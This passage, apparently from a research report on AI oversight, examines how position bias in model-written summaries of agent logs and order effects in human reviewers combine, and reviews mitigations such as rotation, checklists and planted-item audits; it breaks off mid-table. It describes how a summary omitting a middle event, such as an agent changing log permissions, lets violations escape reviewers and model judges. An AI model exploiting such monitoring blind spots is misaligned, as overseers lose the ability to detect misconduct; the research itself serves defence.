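The finding most likely to carry over is that a one-sided summary can shift people's judgment even when they have the balanced material in front of them. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people could see every result that the summary left out. The physicians' heavy use of summaries suggests that training and access to the full record are not enough to make people go back to the source, and a reviewer under pressure to clear a queue has even more reason to rely on the summary.

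Expertise might reduce the effect, but the evidence is uneven. Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits influenced people more when they knew less about the topic, but familiarity made no reliable difference to how summaries of harms affected attitudes. An experienced reviewer might therefore resist a reassuring summary better than a novice would, but react just as strongly to an alarming one. However, familiarity with a topic like raw milk is very different from years of experience reading agent logs, and participants rated their familiarity only after they had seen the page.

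The effect of accountability is harder to judge. Neither the shoppers nor the search users faced any consequences for a bad decision, and the shoppers were not choosing for themselves. An auditor who has to sign a report would probably check more of the record, but that only helps if they check the right part. Wang's participants could not miss the conflict, because all four reviews contradicted the summary. But if a summary leaves out one act among 580 turns, an auditor who opens 20 turns at random has about a 3% chance of finding it. Any other turns they open would probably look routine and seem to confirm the summary.

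For this reason, the shopping experiment probably overstates how well the source corrects a summary in oversight, and delaying the summary, one possible remedy, would do little for a reviewer who only skims the record first.

A direct test would give trained reviewers the same agent transcript and show them, before or after they read it, a summary that is either accurate or omits a known violation. The planted error could follow *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which gave physicians AI recommendations on six medical cases and, for one group, deliberately put mistakes into three of them. The test should record which turns each reviewer opens as well as the final decision. This could distinguish reviewers who never saw the violation from those who saw it but thought it unimportant because of the summary.

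## Whether the two effects compound or cancel

The model's position bias and the overseer's partly cancel if, for example, the model gives too much room to the opening of a record and the overseer gives most weight to the end of the summary. They compound if both favour the same items. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly with people, but a simple calculation shows what each case would look like.

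### A two-stage illustration

Suppose a record contains five equally important items and a summary mentions all of them in source order. The model gives each item a weight that depends on its source position, for example by describing early items at greater length or in stronger words. The reader then gives each item a weight that depends on its summary position. Assume that the two weights multiply:

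influence of an item = model's weight for its source position × reader's weight for its summary position

The weights in the table are invented. The model favours the opening. Over the course of the summary, the recency reader's weights rise from 0.8 to 1.2 and the primacy reader's fall from 1.2 to 0.8.

| Item | Model's weight | Influence on a recency reader | Influence on a primacy reader |
|---|---|---|---|
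| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| First-to-last ratio | 2.5 | 1.7 | 3.75 |

The model alone makes the first item count 2.5 times as much as the last. If the reader has a recency bias and gives the last item 1.5 times the weight of the first, that ratio falls to about 1.7. If the reader has an equally strong primacy bias, it rises to 3.75. A recency reader would have to give the last item 2.5 times the weight of the first to cancel the model's bias completely.

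People often show recency when they weigh clear, conflicting evidence, so the two effects may often partly cancel when the model favours the opening. But models sometimes favour the end of their input, and a reader's recency then compounds the effect. If the model's weights rose from 0.4 to 1.0, the recency reader would make the last item count 3.75 times as much as the first.

### Whether summaries keep the order of the source

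The calculation assumes that the summary follows the record's order. The best evidence is from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared summaries by people with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources ranged from Chinese fiction to EU law. The researchers matched each summary sentence to a passage in the source and calculated Kendall's tau, the share of sentence pairs in source order minus the share in reverse order. A five-sentence summary has ten pairs, so if one pair is reversed, tau is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

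The models followed source order more closely than people did on all five datasets, by 0.03 to 0.19. A gap of 0.19 means that about one more pair in ten was in source order. These differences do not show how closely either group followed source order. Some of the gap may come from matching sentences by shared words, which probably misplaced more of the people's sentences because their vocabulary was more varied.

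Some software keeps source order by design. The system in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) selects sentences from several drafts, matches each one to the most similar source sentence, and sorts the selected sentences by the positions of their matches in the source.

Other summaries end by repeating an earlier point. According to *From Single to Multi* (2024), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to finish a bulleted summary with one or two "takeaway" points. Suppose such a point repeats item 1, and the recency reader gives the repetition a weight of 1.2. If the effects of the two mentions are added together, item 1's influence rises from 0.80 to 2.00, more than four times that of item 5. The reader's recency effect then adds to the model's bias, even though the rest of the summary is in source order.

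In the same study, later bullets were generally less likely to match the facts the summary should have contained. The first few bullets also did badly, because they were often vague opening remarks. If current models show the same pattern, an overseer who relies most on the end of a summary would be relying on its least accurate part.

### What reordering the summary changes

A summary that puts the latest entry first swaps the results in the first table. The recency reader now widens the first-to-last ratio to 3.75, while the primacy reader narrows it to about 1.7.

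Sorting by importance has less obvious effects. Suppose now that item 5 matters most, followed by items 3, 1, 4 and 2. The summary lists them in that order, but the model still gives each the same emphasis as before.

| Place in the summary | Item | Model's weight | Influence on a recency reader | Influence on a primacy reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Second | 3 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
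| Third | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fourth | 4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Last | 2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Moving the most important item to the top raises its influence on the primacy reader from 0.32 to 0.48 but lowers its influence on the recency reader from 0.48 to 0.32. Item 5's influence stays well below item 1's in both cases, because moving a weakly worded sentence does not strengthen its wording. An organisation that wants its summaries to lead with the most serious finding should therefore also check how fully the model describes that finding.

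The model may also rank the items badly. If position bias affects how it rates importance, it could put items from the opening of the record at the top, and the result would look much like source order. Readers would have good reason to give those items extra weight, because a ranked list is supposed to put the most important items first.

### Why reading order cannot restore an omission

A low average weight can arise in two ways. Item 5's weight of 0.4 might mean that every summary mentions it weakly. It might also mean that 40% of summaries give it full emphasis and 60% leave it out. The item's average influence on the recency reader is 0.48 in both cases, but the consequences differ. Suppose an overseer investigates any item whose influence is above 0.45:

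- If every summary mentions the item weakly, its influence is always 0.48, and the overseer always investigates.
- If 60% of summaries leave it out, its influence is 1.2 in the other 40% and zero in the rest. The overseer investigates 40% of the time, and no amount of recency can raise that figure.

A reader's opposite bias can therefore offset misplaced emphasis, but it cannot restore a missing item. This makes middle neglect especially hard to correct. If the model leaves out an item from the middle of the record, that item gets no weight, regardless of the order in which the overseer reads the summary.

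Models sometimes neglect the middle in this way. *ARC* (2025) measured how well models' summaries covered the arguments in long legal cases. The models drew more on the two ends of a case than on its middle, whereas human summaries showed no fixed pattern. In the paper's other document collection, the human summaries were closer to the models' pattern, so document structure may explain the bias there but not in the legal cases. The method traced sentences by shared words, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

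Summaries can also skip part of the middle completely. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o read one document at a time and update a running summary. On three of their datasets, the researchers could not trace anything in the final summaries to some of the middle documents. The model tended either to keep its existing summary or to rewrite it around the latest document. An agent that repeatedly condenses its own history could lose events in the same way.

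Asking a second model to check the summary may not help much. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave model judges the transcript of a medical consultation and two versions of the note, one correct and one with a single planted error. They measured how reliably each of eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score, where guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. They attribute this gap to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. People may not share this weakness, since physicians in another study cited in the paper caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

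One objection to the asymmetry is that readers can sometimes fill a gap from their own knowledge. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies AI assistants that leave out critical information because they have stored a user's preference for short answers. To test whether this led to worse decisions, the researchers had another model, GPT-6 Luna, play a user who read the answer and made a plan. The share of plans that were harmful or uninformed was 20% in the baseline condition and 23% in the worst of the other conditions, and the remaining differences were small enough to be chance. The researchers think the effect was small because the reader model had knowledge of its own and was less confident after very short answers.

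This objection is reasonable when the missing item is general knowledge, such as a common drug interaction. It hardly applies to events in a particular record, because expertise would not tell a reviewer that this agent changed its log permissions at turn 290. The researchers also describe their result as weak and leave open whether it holds for human readers.

### Where multiplication breaks down

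The illustration assumes that readers give each item a fixed weight based on its position and know only what they read in the summary. Real readers may distrust the summary, ignore it or open the record.

General distrust reduces the influence of an AI summary but not the imbalance between its items. If a reader gives every item half as much weight, the first item still has the same influence relative to the last. To correct the imbalance, the reader has to distrust some parts more than others, and a fluent summary contains few clues about which parts.

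Opening the record makes a bigger difference. Suppose a reader takes 80% of their impression from the summary and 20% from the record, where they give every item a weight of 1. For a summary in source order, the first-to-last ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4 for the recency reader and from 3.75 to about 2.5 for the primacy reader. An omitted item now has an influence of 0.2 instead of zero. But this assumes the reader samples the whole record evenly, which few people could do with 580 turns.

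Even readers who have both the source and the summary may not identify the same omissions as a careful check. In a small study in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read medical sources alongside AI summaries and highlighted important sentences that the summaries lacked. They independently highlighted 52% of the sentences that the paper's software had flagged as omissions. They may have overlooked the rest or thought them unimportant. All three were co-authors of the paper, and the researchers treat the findings as preliminary.

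Readers also respond unevenly to summaries. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, about half of the ratings did not change after the AI summary. A follow-up analysis separated whether people changed their rating from how much they changed it. When the sources agreed, the summary was less likely than the reviews to change a rating, but the ratings that did change moved by about the same amount for either source. An average weight can therefore combine many readers who ignored the summary with others who gave it a lot of weight. The five-point scale may exaggerate this split because it cannot register small changes of opinion.

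A reader's response to one item can also depend on the item before it. In Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, evidence has more effect when it contradicts a strong existing belief. Suppose a record has a suspicious item worth +0.4, followed by an innocent explanation worth −0.4. An overseer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the agent misused its access and is fully sensitive to both kinds of evidence. The summary gives the suspicious item full emphasis but the explanation only 40%, so the explanation is worth −0.16.

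| What the overseer reads, and how | Final belief |
|---|---|
| Both items, judged together with no order effect | 0.62 |
| Suspicious item first, judged step by step | 0.59 |
| Explanation first, judged step by step | 0.65 |
| Suspicious item only, judged either way | 0.70 |

With equal emphasis and no order effect, belief would stay at 0.50. The model's bias alone raises it to 0.62, and recency removes only about a quarter of that increase when the summary keeps source order. Swapping the two sentences changes the final belief by 0.06, compared with 0.16 when both have full strength, because playing down the later item also weakens the contrast that produces recency. On this account, the two stages are not independent, and a reader's recency may correct a biased summary less than its effect on a balanced one would suggest.

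Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths report in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* that the timing of a question affects many models differently from people, and that newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. When a summary ends in a model's verdict, the opposite biases of model and reader may not cancel. The reader receives the verdict as one more item in the summary, and anyone who simply accepts it takes on the model's bias uncorrected.

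### What existing experiments leave open

Each of the closest experiments covers only part of the process from record to decision. Ma varied the order in which a model read three news articles, but nobody made judgments from the summaries. Alessa and colleagues compared people who read summaries with people who read the original reviews, without varying the order of either. Wang and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues in their search experiment, changed the position of the whole summary but not the order of the items inside it. The Polish study of judges and lawyers reversed the two halves of short case summaries, but not the order of the underlying files.

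*Inferring Strategies for Sentence Ordering in Multidocument News Summarization* (2011) took ten automatic news summaries that judges had marked down for poor order and reordered the sentences without changing them. Judges then rated how comprehensible each version was, with no judge seeing both versions of a summary. They found seven of the ten originals incomprehensible. The reordered versions seemed to do better, but with so few summaries the difference was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The study measured comprehension rather than opinion, but the same problem could affect any experiment that reorders summaries. If the new order is confusing, readers may change their judgment because they can't follow the summary.

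### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would follow one critical item from the record to the reviewer's decision. The record could consist of entries from sub-agents working in parallel, so that entry order carries no information. Researchers would plant the log-permission change at the start, middle or end, and have a model summarise each version many times.

Reordering the record matters because a model may favour the opening for its content rather than its position. In *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (2024), Claude 2 took most of its material from the beginning of financial reports. When the researchers shuffled the sentences, it drew evenly on all parts of the shuffled text, but still mostly chose sentences from the original opening. It evidently selected those sentences for their importance. Without the shuffling, this preference would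 have looked like position bias.

The critical item should also appear only once. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they examined in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of their 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed their checks. If a later log entry refers back to the permission change, a summary might include the change even if the model neglects the original entry.

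The reviewers would fall into three groups:

- **Summaries as the model wrote them.** These reviewers would show the combined effect of both stages, including any omissions.
- **Summaries with a controlled order.** All of these would mention the critical item, which would come first, in the middle or last. Every sentence would have to make sense in any position.
- **The full record.** These reviewers would read the entries themselves, with the item at the start, in the middle or at the end.

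The controlled summaries should combine each source position with each summary position. Within every group, half of the reviewers would give a rating after each sentence or section, and half would give one rating at the end. All reviewers would then decide whether to investigate the agent.

Researchers could then measure omission, emphasis and reader effects separately. To measure omission, they would count how many summaries omit the item at each source position, which requires no reviewers. To measure emphasis, they would take the summaries that mention the item, move it to the same place in each, and compare reviewers' decisions. Any remaining difference between source positions would come from the wording or the space the model gave the item. To measure reader effects, they would show reviewers the same sentences in different orders.

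A further calculation combines the first and last stages:

chance of catching the item = (share of summaries that include it × chance of catching it when included) + (share that omit it × chance of catching it when omitted)

Suppose 90% of summaries include an item when it is at the start of the record and 60% when it is in the middle. Reviewers catch the item 80% of the time when the summary includes it. When the summary omits it, they still catch it 10% of the time, because a few open the record at the right place. They would then catch 73% of items from the start and 52% from the middle. Reordering the summary could not close that gap, because even if reviewers caught every middle item that the summary included, the figure would rise only to 64%.

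To find out whether the effects compound or cancel, researchers would average the results from the controlled summaries over all summary positions, which evens out the reader's order effect. They would compare that average with the results from a group that read the same summaries in source order. If the difference between early and late items is larger in source order, the reader's bias adds to the model's, and if it is smaller, the reader's bias offsets it. The answer might well differ between reviewers who rate step by step and those who rate once.

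The group with the full record is necessary because reviewers who read hundreds of entries may themselves miss an item in the middle more often than the model does. In that case, the summary would help them despite its uneven coverage.

The experiment would have to be large. About 360 decisions in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% of reviewers catching the item. Detecting a 10-point change in such a difference between two reading orders would take about 700 decisions in each of four groups, or roughly 2,800 in total. Each reviewer could judge several records, which would reduce the number of people needed. But someone who has just found one hidden violation will look harder for the next, so most of the records each reviewer sees should contain none.

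## Ways of making summaries less dependent on order

An organisation can try to make summaries less dependent on order by changing the prompt, splitting the record, summarising it in several orders, or having the model list the facts before it writes. Most of these methods need extra model calls, and some have made summaries worse. Researchers have tested them mainly on small models or on models from 2024 and 2025. They may be less necessary for thinking models. Li and colleagues found that extended reasoning nearly removed position bias in question answering, but nobody seems to have shown the same for summaries.

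### Telling the model where to look

The easiest method is to add one line to the prompt. Wan and colleagues told GPT-4o to focus on the top, middle or bottom documents. Telling it to focus on the bottom made summaries more faithful to the last document on four of five datasets. Telling it to focus on the middle made them more faithful to the middle document on every dataset except DiverseSumm, where the sixth of ten documents benefited instead of the fifth. Both are in the middle, so this is barely an exception. The researchers did not tune the prompts carefully, and better wording might help more.

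The drawback is that someone has to know which part to name. An overseer who suspected something happened around turn 290 could read those turns instead. Without a suspicion, they could ask for three summaries, each focused on a different part, but that triples the summarizing work and leaves them with three texts to reconcile.

Asking the model to pay equal attention to everything is less reliable. Xu and colleagues gave this instruction to two small open models that were summarising videos. It did not consistently even out coverage for Qwen3-VL-8B. InternVL3.5-8B covered cooking videos more evenly, but partly because it covered the first and last videos less well, a loss that an organisation measuring only evenness would have missed.

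The same researchers also tried asking InternVL3.5-14B for one summary per call, while still giving it all the videos each time. With four videos, coverage rose by 2.9 percentage points at the positions that had done worst, and the summaries got longer. With two videos, coverage at the weaker position fell by 4.1 points. Summarizing four videos this way takes four calls that each process the whole input, which is a lot of computation for such a mixed result.

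The labels caused part of the problem, because the prompt numbered the videos from zero and the model sometimes treated "video 1" as the first video. Numbering from one raised coverage of the second video by 4.2 points. Software that prompts a model about one sub-agent at a time should probably use distinctive names instead of numbers.

### Summarising the record in pieces

In hierarchical merging, a model summarises each document separately and then merges the summaries, either all at once or two at a time. Five documents need five calls for the first stage and between one and four for the merging. Source position cannot affect the first stage, because each document is alone in the input, but it can matter when the model reads several summaries to merge them.

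Merged summaries were less faithful than ordinary ones on every dataset Wan and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that an error in a partial summary becomes part of the text summarized at the next stage. *SPD-RAG* (2026) cites Ou and Lapata, who found that merging can amplify invented statements, and adopts their remedy of replacing the intermediate summaries with relevant passages from the source.

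Wan and colleagues compared these methods by faithfulness, so their results do not show whether merging kept items that an ordinary summary would have dropped. An overseer who worries more about omissions than small errors might still prefer merging.

*BERAG* (2026) describes a question-answering method that processes each document separately and combines the predictions with a formula that ignores position. A model trained for this method scored the same wherever the right document stood in a list of 20, whereas the ordinary Qwen3-VL model strongly favoured the first four places. It is unclear how well this would work for summaries, which may need to combine different information from every document instead of finding one answer.

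In incremental updating, the model rewrites a running summary after each document. When GPT-4o used this method, its summaries left out some middle documents altogether. Wan and colleagues conclude that the method replaces middle neglect with a recency bias. Updating also lowered faithfulness on every dataset except MultiXScience. *CourtPressGER* (2025), a paper on summaries of German court decisions, cites earlier work in which updating preserved detail but could make summaries of large documents incoherent.

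A running summary can also lose an item because of where the item appears in it. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a user's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that GPT-6 Luna kept rewriting. After session 8, the fact was 40% of the way through a 340-word summary. By session 30, it was 93% of the way through 1,255 words. The next five rewrites all exceeded the word limit, the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each, and the fact disappeared during those rewrites. A change to log permissions could disappear in the same way, although software could prevent this by protecting certain lines and cutting others.

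Another option is never to rewrite earlier notes. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a system that Airbnb's support staff use. After every message or call, a model reads the conversation and the existing notes and adds only what is new. A second, smaller model discards trivial notes, and staff can correct the rest. The system reduced time per case by 3% compared with a single summary at the end. In a separate comparison on 1,200 conversations, summaries built from chunks of 200 or 500 words were less truthful and less concise.

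Wu and colleagues' design should protect early notes from later rewriting, though they did not test the effect of order. Each event is also near the end of the input when the model decides whether to note it. But the model has to decide before it has processed later events. A permission change at turn 290 may look trivial until data leaks at turn 500, and by then the model is checking for new events.

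### Giving each part a fixed share of the summary

Alessa and colleagues tried to guarantee balance by splitting each source into thirds, summarising each third separately and giving the three parts 33%, 34% and 33% of the total length. They also tested Mirostat, which changes how a model picks its words. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Mirostat adjusts the temperature after every token to keep the text about equally predictable throughout:

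new setting = old setting − 0.1 × (surprise of the last token − 2.0)

The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and the temperature is *e* raised to the power of the setting. If a token has a surprise of 3.0, the setting falls by 0.1 and the temperature by about 10%, which makes the next token more predictable. This was meant to stop the model from dwelling on the opening sentences. The method needs no extra calls, but it requires control over how the model samples words.

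The primacy score, as before, is the share of summaries that resemble the first third of the source clearly more than the middle third:

| Model and material | Ordinary summary | Fixed budget for each third | Mirostat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, product reviews | 7.4% | 15.4% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news interviews | 5.1% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, product reviews | 7.0% | 15.1% | 15.5% |
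| Llama-3-8B, news interviews | 4.0% | 9.0% | 18.3% |
| Phi-3-mini, product reviews | 5.4% | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| Phi-3-mini, news interviews | 4.9% | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The fixed budget raised the score every time, and Mirostat lowered it only once. That one improvement amounts to 12 reviews out of 1,000 and could be due to chance. Alessa and colleagues conclude that both methods showed promise against positional bias, but these figures give little support for that.

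However, the fixed budget may be less harmful than it looks. For Llama-3-8B on product reviews, it raised the summary's average similarity to the first third of the source from 0.855 to 0.925 and to the middle third from 0.837 to 0.904. The summaries resembled every part of the source more closely, and the gap between the first and middle thirds barely changed.

The baseline is also suspect, because all 15 methods that the researchers tried on this model's summaries raised the primacy score. Even a short reminder to be unbiased and cover every part raised it from 7.0% to 22.9%. The ordinary summaries may have differed in some other way, such as length. Among the methods, randomly shuffling the sentences had the lowest score on both reviews and interviews, and the fixed budget had the second lowest.

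A more basic objection is that equal space is wrong when important events are unevenly spread. Suppose a log has ten important events, with one in the first third, seven in the middle and two in the last. If each sentence covers one event, a six-sentence summary with two sentences for each third can include every important event from the first and last thirds but only two of the seven from the middle. The equal split would then cause middle neglect even in a model with no position bias.

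Relevant information is often spread unevenly through real records. *Budget-Aware Routing for Long Clinical Text* (2026) reports that hospital discharge notes tend to put it first. When a model could read only 256 tokens of a note, it scored 1.7 points higher with tokens taken from the beginning than with tokens taken in shuffled order. With 512 tokens or more, the difference was negligible. Giving each part of a record an equal share would therefore do the most harm in very short summaries, such as the one-liners that emergency physicians want.

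Giving each video equal space does not guarantee equal coverage either. In one of Xu and colleagues' four-video tests, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote about 67 words on each of the first three videos, but covered 44% of the description for the first and about 41% for the second and third. On longer household videos, the coverage gap between the outer and middle videos grew from 2.3 to 4.2 points when the researchers asked for six sentences per video instead of two.

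A fixed share of the summary for each part of the record probably works better as a minimum. The model could give every part at least one sentence and divide the remaining space by importance, although its importance ratings might also depend on order.

### Running the record in several orders

Counterbalancing means using several orders so that each item appears equally often in each position. Experimenters do this with human reviewers, and software can do it with a model's input. The earlier two-stage illustration gave five equally important items the weights 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 according to source position. Reversing the input gives the first item the weight of the last position, and so on:

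| Item | Forward | Reversed | Average of the two | Average of five rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Two runs, one in the original order and one in reverse, remove the first item's advantage over the last, but the middle item still gets slightly less weight. Reversal does not reduce a symmetric U-shaped bias. If the weights are 1.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, the third item gets 0.4 in both runs because its position doesn't change.

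Rotation solves this by moving the first item to the end before each new run. The orders are 1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1, 3-4-5-1-2, 4-5-1-2-3 and 5-1-2-3-4. Every item occupies every position once, so all five have the same average weight whichever positions the bias favours. In this example, that weight is 3.3 ÷ 5 = 0.66. Rotation takes five runs, whereas trying every possible order would take 120. However, it keeps most neighbours together, with item 2 directly after item 1 in four of the five runs, so it cannot remove an effect that one item has on the next.

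Combining the results is the harder step. In multiple-choice tests, researchers can average the model's answers over the different orders. *Hearing the Order* (2025) notes that this consistently reduces position bias but takes extra computing. Five pieces of prose can't be averaged so simply. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o write summaries from all permutations of the input and then combine them, but the result was less faithful than an ordinary summary.

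Voting on individual items would avoid the need for a model to blend the prose. Suppose the weights are the chances that a summary mentions an item, and the final list keeps any item that at least three of the five summaries mention. If the runs are independent, every item has about an 80% chance of making the list. In a single forward run, the chances range from 100% for the first item to 40% for the last. Because the vote makes the first item less certain to appear, an overseer who fears omissions might keep everything that any run mentions and accept a longer list. Items that appear in some orders but not others would also be worth checking more closely.

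Rotation suits documents that do not depend on one another, such as news articles, witness statements or reports from sub-agents that worked in parallel. In Ma's experiment, the summary leaned towards whichever of three articles came first. Rotation would put each article first once. Ma also cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal, in which sorting tweets by dialect could make a summary favour the group that came first. A single fixed order would repeat that preference in every summary.

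Reordering a chronological log can mislead the model, because the log's order carries information. In Chu's example of an approval that Ben Mehta later withdrew, a rotation could put the withdrawal first, and the model could reasonably conclude that the approval still stands. Shuffling can also change a summary's tone. When Alessa and colleagues shuffled the sentences of product reviews, the share of Llama-3-8B's summaries whose tone differed from the original rose from 14.5% to 21.2%.

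For agent logs, a safer version is to rotate whole blocks, such as everything one sub-agent did, and keep the order within each block. Timestamps would help the model recover the true sequence. But if the sub-agents exchanged messages or changed the same files, even moving whole blocks could separate a cause from its effect.

### Listing the facts before writing

A model that writes a summary has to find the important facts and decide which deserve space. Checklist extraction separates these tasks by asking for specific facts first. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) tested this on US civil rights cases, using a list of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties, the remedy sought and the terms of any settlement.

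Twelve models first summarised 100 cases of roughly 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, with the checklist definitions in the prompt. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 55% of the checklist information found in the expert summaries. It did very well on filing dates but scored between 0.00 and 0.12 out of 1 on the three settlement items. Settlements usually appear near the end of the case documents, and Gemini could read even the longest cases in full. This is not clear evidence of position bias, though, because settlements are also rare and appear in few places, while the parties' names recur throughout.

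Dou and colleagues then had a model work through each case in chunks of 16,000 tokens, adding to the checklist as it went. The resulting checklists included 28 percentage points more of the expected information than the top five models' summaries, and 37 points more for settlements. Some of the gain must come from length, since a checklist does not have to fit into a few hundred words, but it is still the largest gain in coverage from any of these methods.

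Working through every chunk also produced more errors and took more computing. Once a wrong value entered the checklist, it tended to stay there. The researchers also built an agent that searches the case documents and reads selected passages, with a separate copy for each checklist item. The agent used 59% fewer tokens than working through every chunk with the same model and had a better overall score, but it found less of the expected information. Working through every chunk is therefore better when an omission would do more harm than a false lead.

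A checklist also helps only with facts that someone thought to put on it. In 78% of cases, the expert summary contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts. An agent could misbehave in a way that no checklist mentions, so overseers would still need an open-ended summary. Dou and colleagues leave the next step, writing summaries from completed checklists, to future work.

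The model can also draw up the list itself. Fox and colleagues found that their model judges were close to guessing when they looked for omissions in medical notes. Different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt optimisation did not make the judges useful. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. A question such as "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" gives the judge a specific fact to look for, unlike "Is anything missing?"

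They built two versions. The first used separate calls for the stages. It flagged 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. The second put the whole procedure into a single prompt. It flagged 36.9% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes, at about a tenth of the cost when there was one note per consultation. Both versions missed most of the flawed notes, and did especially badly when a fact missing from one part of the note was still mentioned elsewhere in it.

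Order can affect this method too, because a model that neglects the middle of a record may leave middle events off its list. Making the list from short chunks, as Dou and colleagues did, should reduce that risk.

### Auditing a summariser with planted items

A method that worked on court cases may not work on an organisation's own records, but the organisation can test this with the first stage of the experiment described earlier, which needs no reviewers. An auditor takes an entry that any good summary should mention, inserts it at different positions in copies of a record, and counts how often the summaries include it.

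Testing five positions with 100 summaries each takes 500 summaries and gives each percentage a margin of error of up to about 10 points. The summaries should come from many different records, since a hundred runs on one log mostly show how the system handles that log. The auditor can then repeat the test with rotation, a focus prompt or a checklist to see whether the weak positions improve. The test is also worth repeating after a model update, because position effects differ between models.

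The planted items must differ only in position. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model found all the planted facts in 25% of attempts when there were four, but in 85% when there were eight. More facts should not have made the task easier. The software had placed more of the eight facts near the end of the input, where they were easier to find, so the researchers discarded the result and used fixed positions. An auditor who plants one violation in some logs and several in others could make the same mistake.

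Planting items tests a system but cannot reveal what a particular summary has left out. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, propose a way to check a finished summary for a particular fact. They change that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" of schools to "two thirds", and leave the summary as it is. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's wording is given each version of the source:

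dependence = average log-probability per token with the original source − the same average with the changed source

The change should make the summary's wording less probable if the summary mentions the fact, and should make little difference otherwise.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair left out a fact that the other included. They measured how often the method ranked a randomly chosen summary with an omission as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without, where guessing would score 50%. When they averaged over up to three altered versions of the fact, the method scored 76–83%, depending on the model. The best method that only read the text scored 64%.

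But much of that advantage may come from wording. Rephrasing the fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities, and after Karkehabadi and colleagues adjusted for this, a version with one altered fact scored only 59–62%. They also limited each source to 3,500 characters and did not vary the fact's position. To look for middle neglect, an auditor would have to apply the method to facts from every part of a much longer record, where its accuracy is unknown.

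## Ways of showing evidence to reviewers that reduce order effects

Even a balanced summary has to present its findings in some order, and an organisation has more control over how reviewers see the summary than over the model. It can change when reviewers give a score, how the findings appear on screen and what reviewers read before the summary. Psychologists, auditors and forensic scientists have tried several such changes, but apparently never with AI summaries of agent runs.

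### One judgment after all the evidence

The easiest change is to remove the score boxes after each section of a review form and ask for one rating at the end. The best support comes from Qiao and Lagnado, who found a reliable order effect only when people judged the latest evidence piece by piece. Engel and colleagues' mock jurors saw the evidence in isolated pieces and showed a recency effect even with a single final verdict, so one rating probably works best if the reviewer can see all the findings at once.

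However, judging everything at once can make people less accurate. In *Improving judgment accuracy by sequential adjustment*, Luan, Schooler and Tan (2019) asked 98 jewellers and car salespeople in Singapore to estimate the price of diamonds or the fuel economy of cars. Each estimate depended on two clues, such as a diamond's weight in carats and its colour grade. Participants saw both clues together in half of the trials, and in the rest they made an estimate from one clue and adjusted it after seeing the other. Step-by-step estimates followed the true values more closely in three of the four groups of professionals, and the fourth group was already very accurate. Students who judged step by step did about as well as professionals who saw both clues at once.

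The order of the clues seemed to matter too. In an experiment with 192 students, step-by-step estimates beat simultaneous ones when carat weight came first, but not when colour, a much weaker guide to price, came first. The difference between the two orders fell just short of statistical significance.

Participants in Luan and colleagues' study combined two numbers and learned the right answer after every trial. A reviewer working out what an agent did and why gets no such feedback and has to fit many events together, so a single final judgment seems better for that task. For a numerical estimate, such as the cost of an incident, it may be better to start with the strongest clue and adjust.

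### Showing the items side by side

Schreiner, Rebholz and colleagues, in *Effects of Scientific Evidence Presentation Formats Point to a Memory-Sampling Mechanism*, tested whether showing all the evidence together helps. They asked 930 US residents how likely several psychological hypotheses were to be true, showed them invented study results, and asked again. People changed their beliefs more when the results appeared together than when they appeared one at a time.

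More updating is not the same as less order bias. Updating is the distance between a person's first and final beliefs, while order bias is the difference between the final beliefs of people who saw the same items in different orders. Invented figures show how both can rise together, for people who all start at 50%:

| Display | Final belief, supporting results last | Final belief, supporting results first | Average change | Order gap |
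|---|---|---|---|---|
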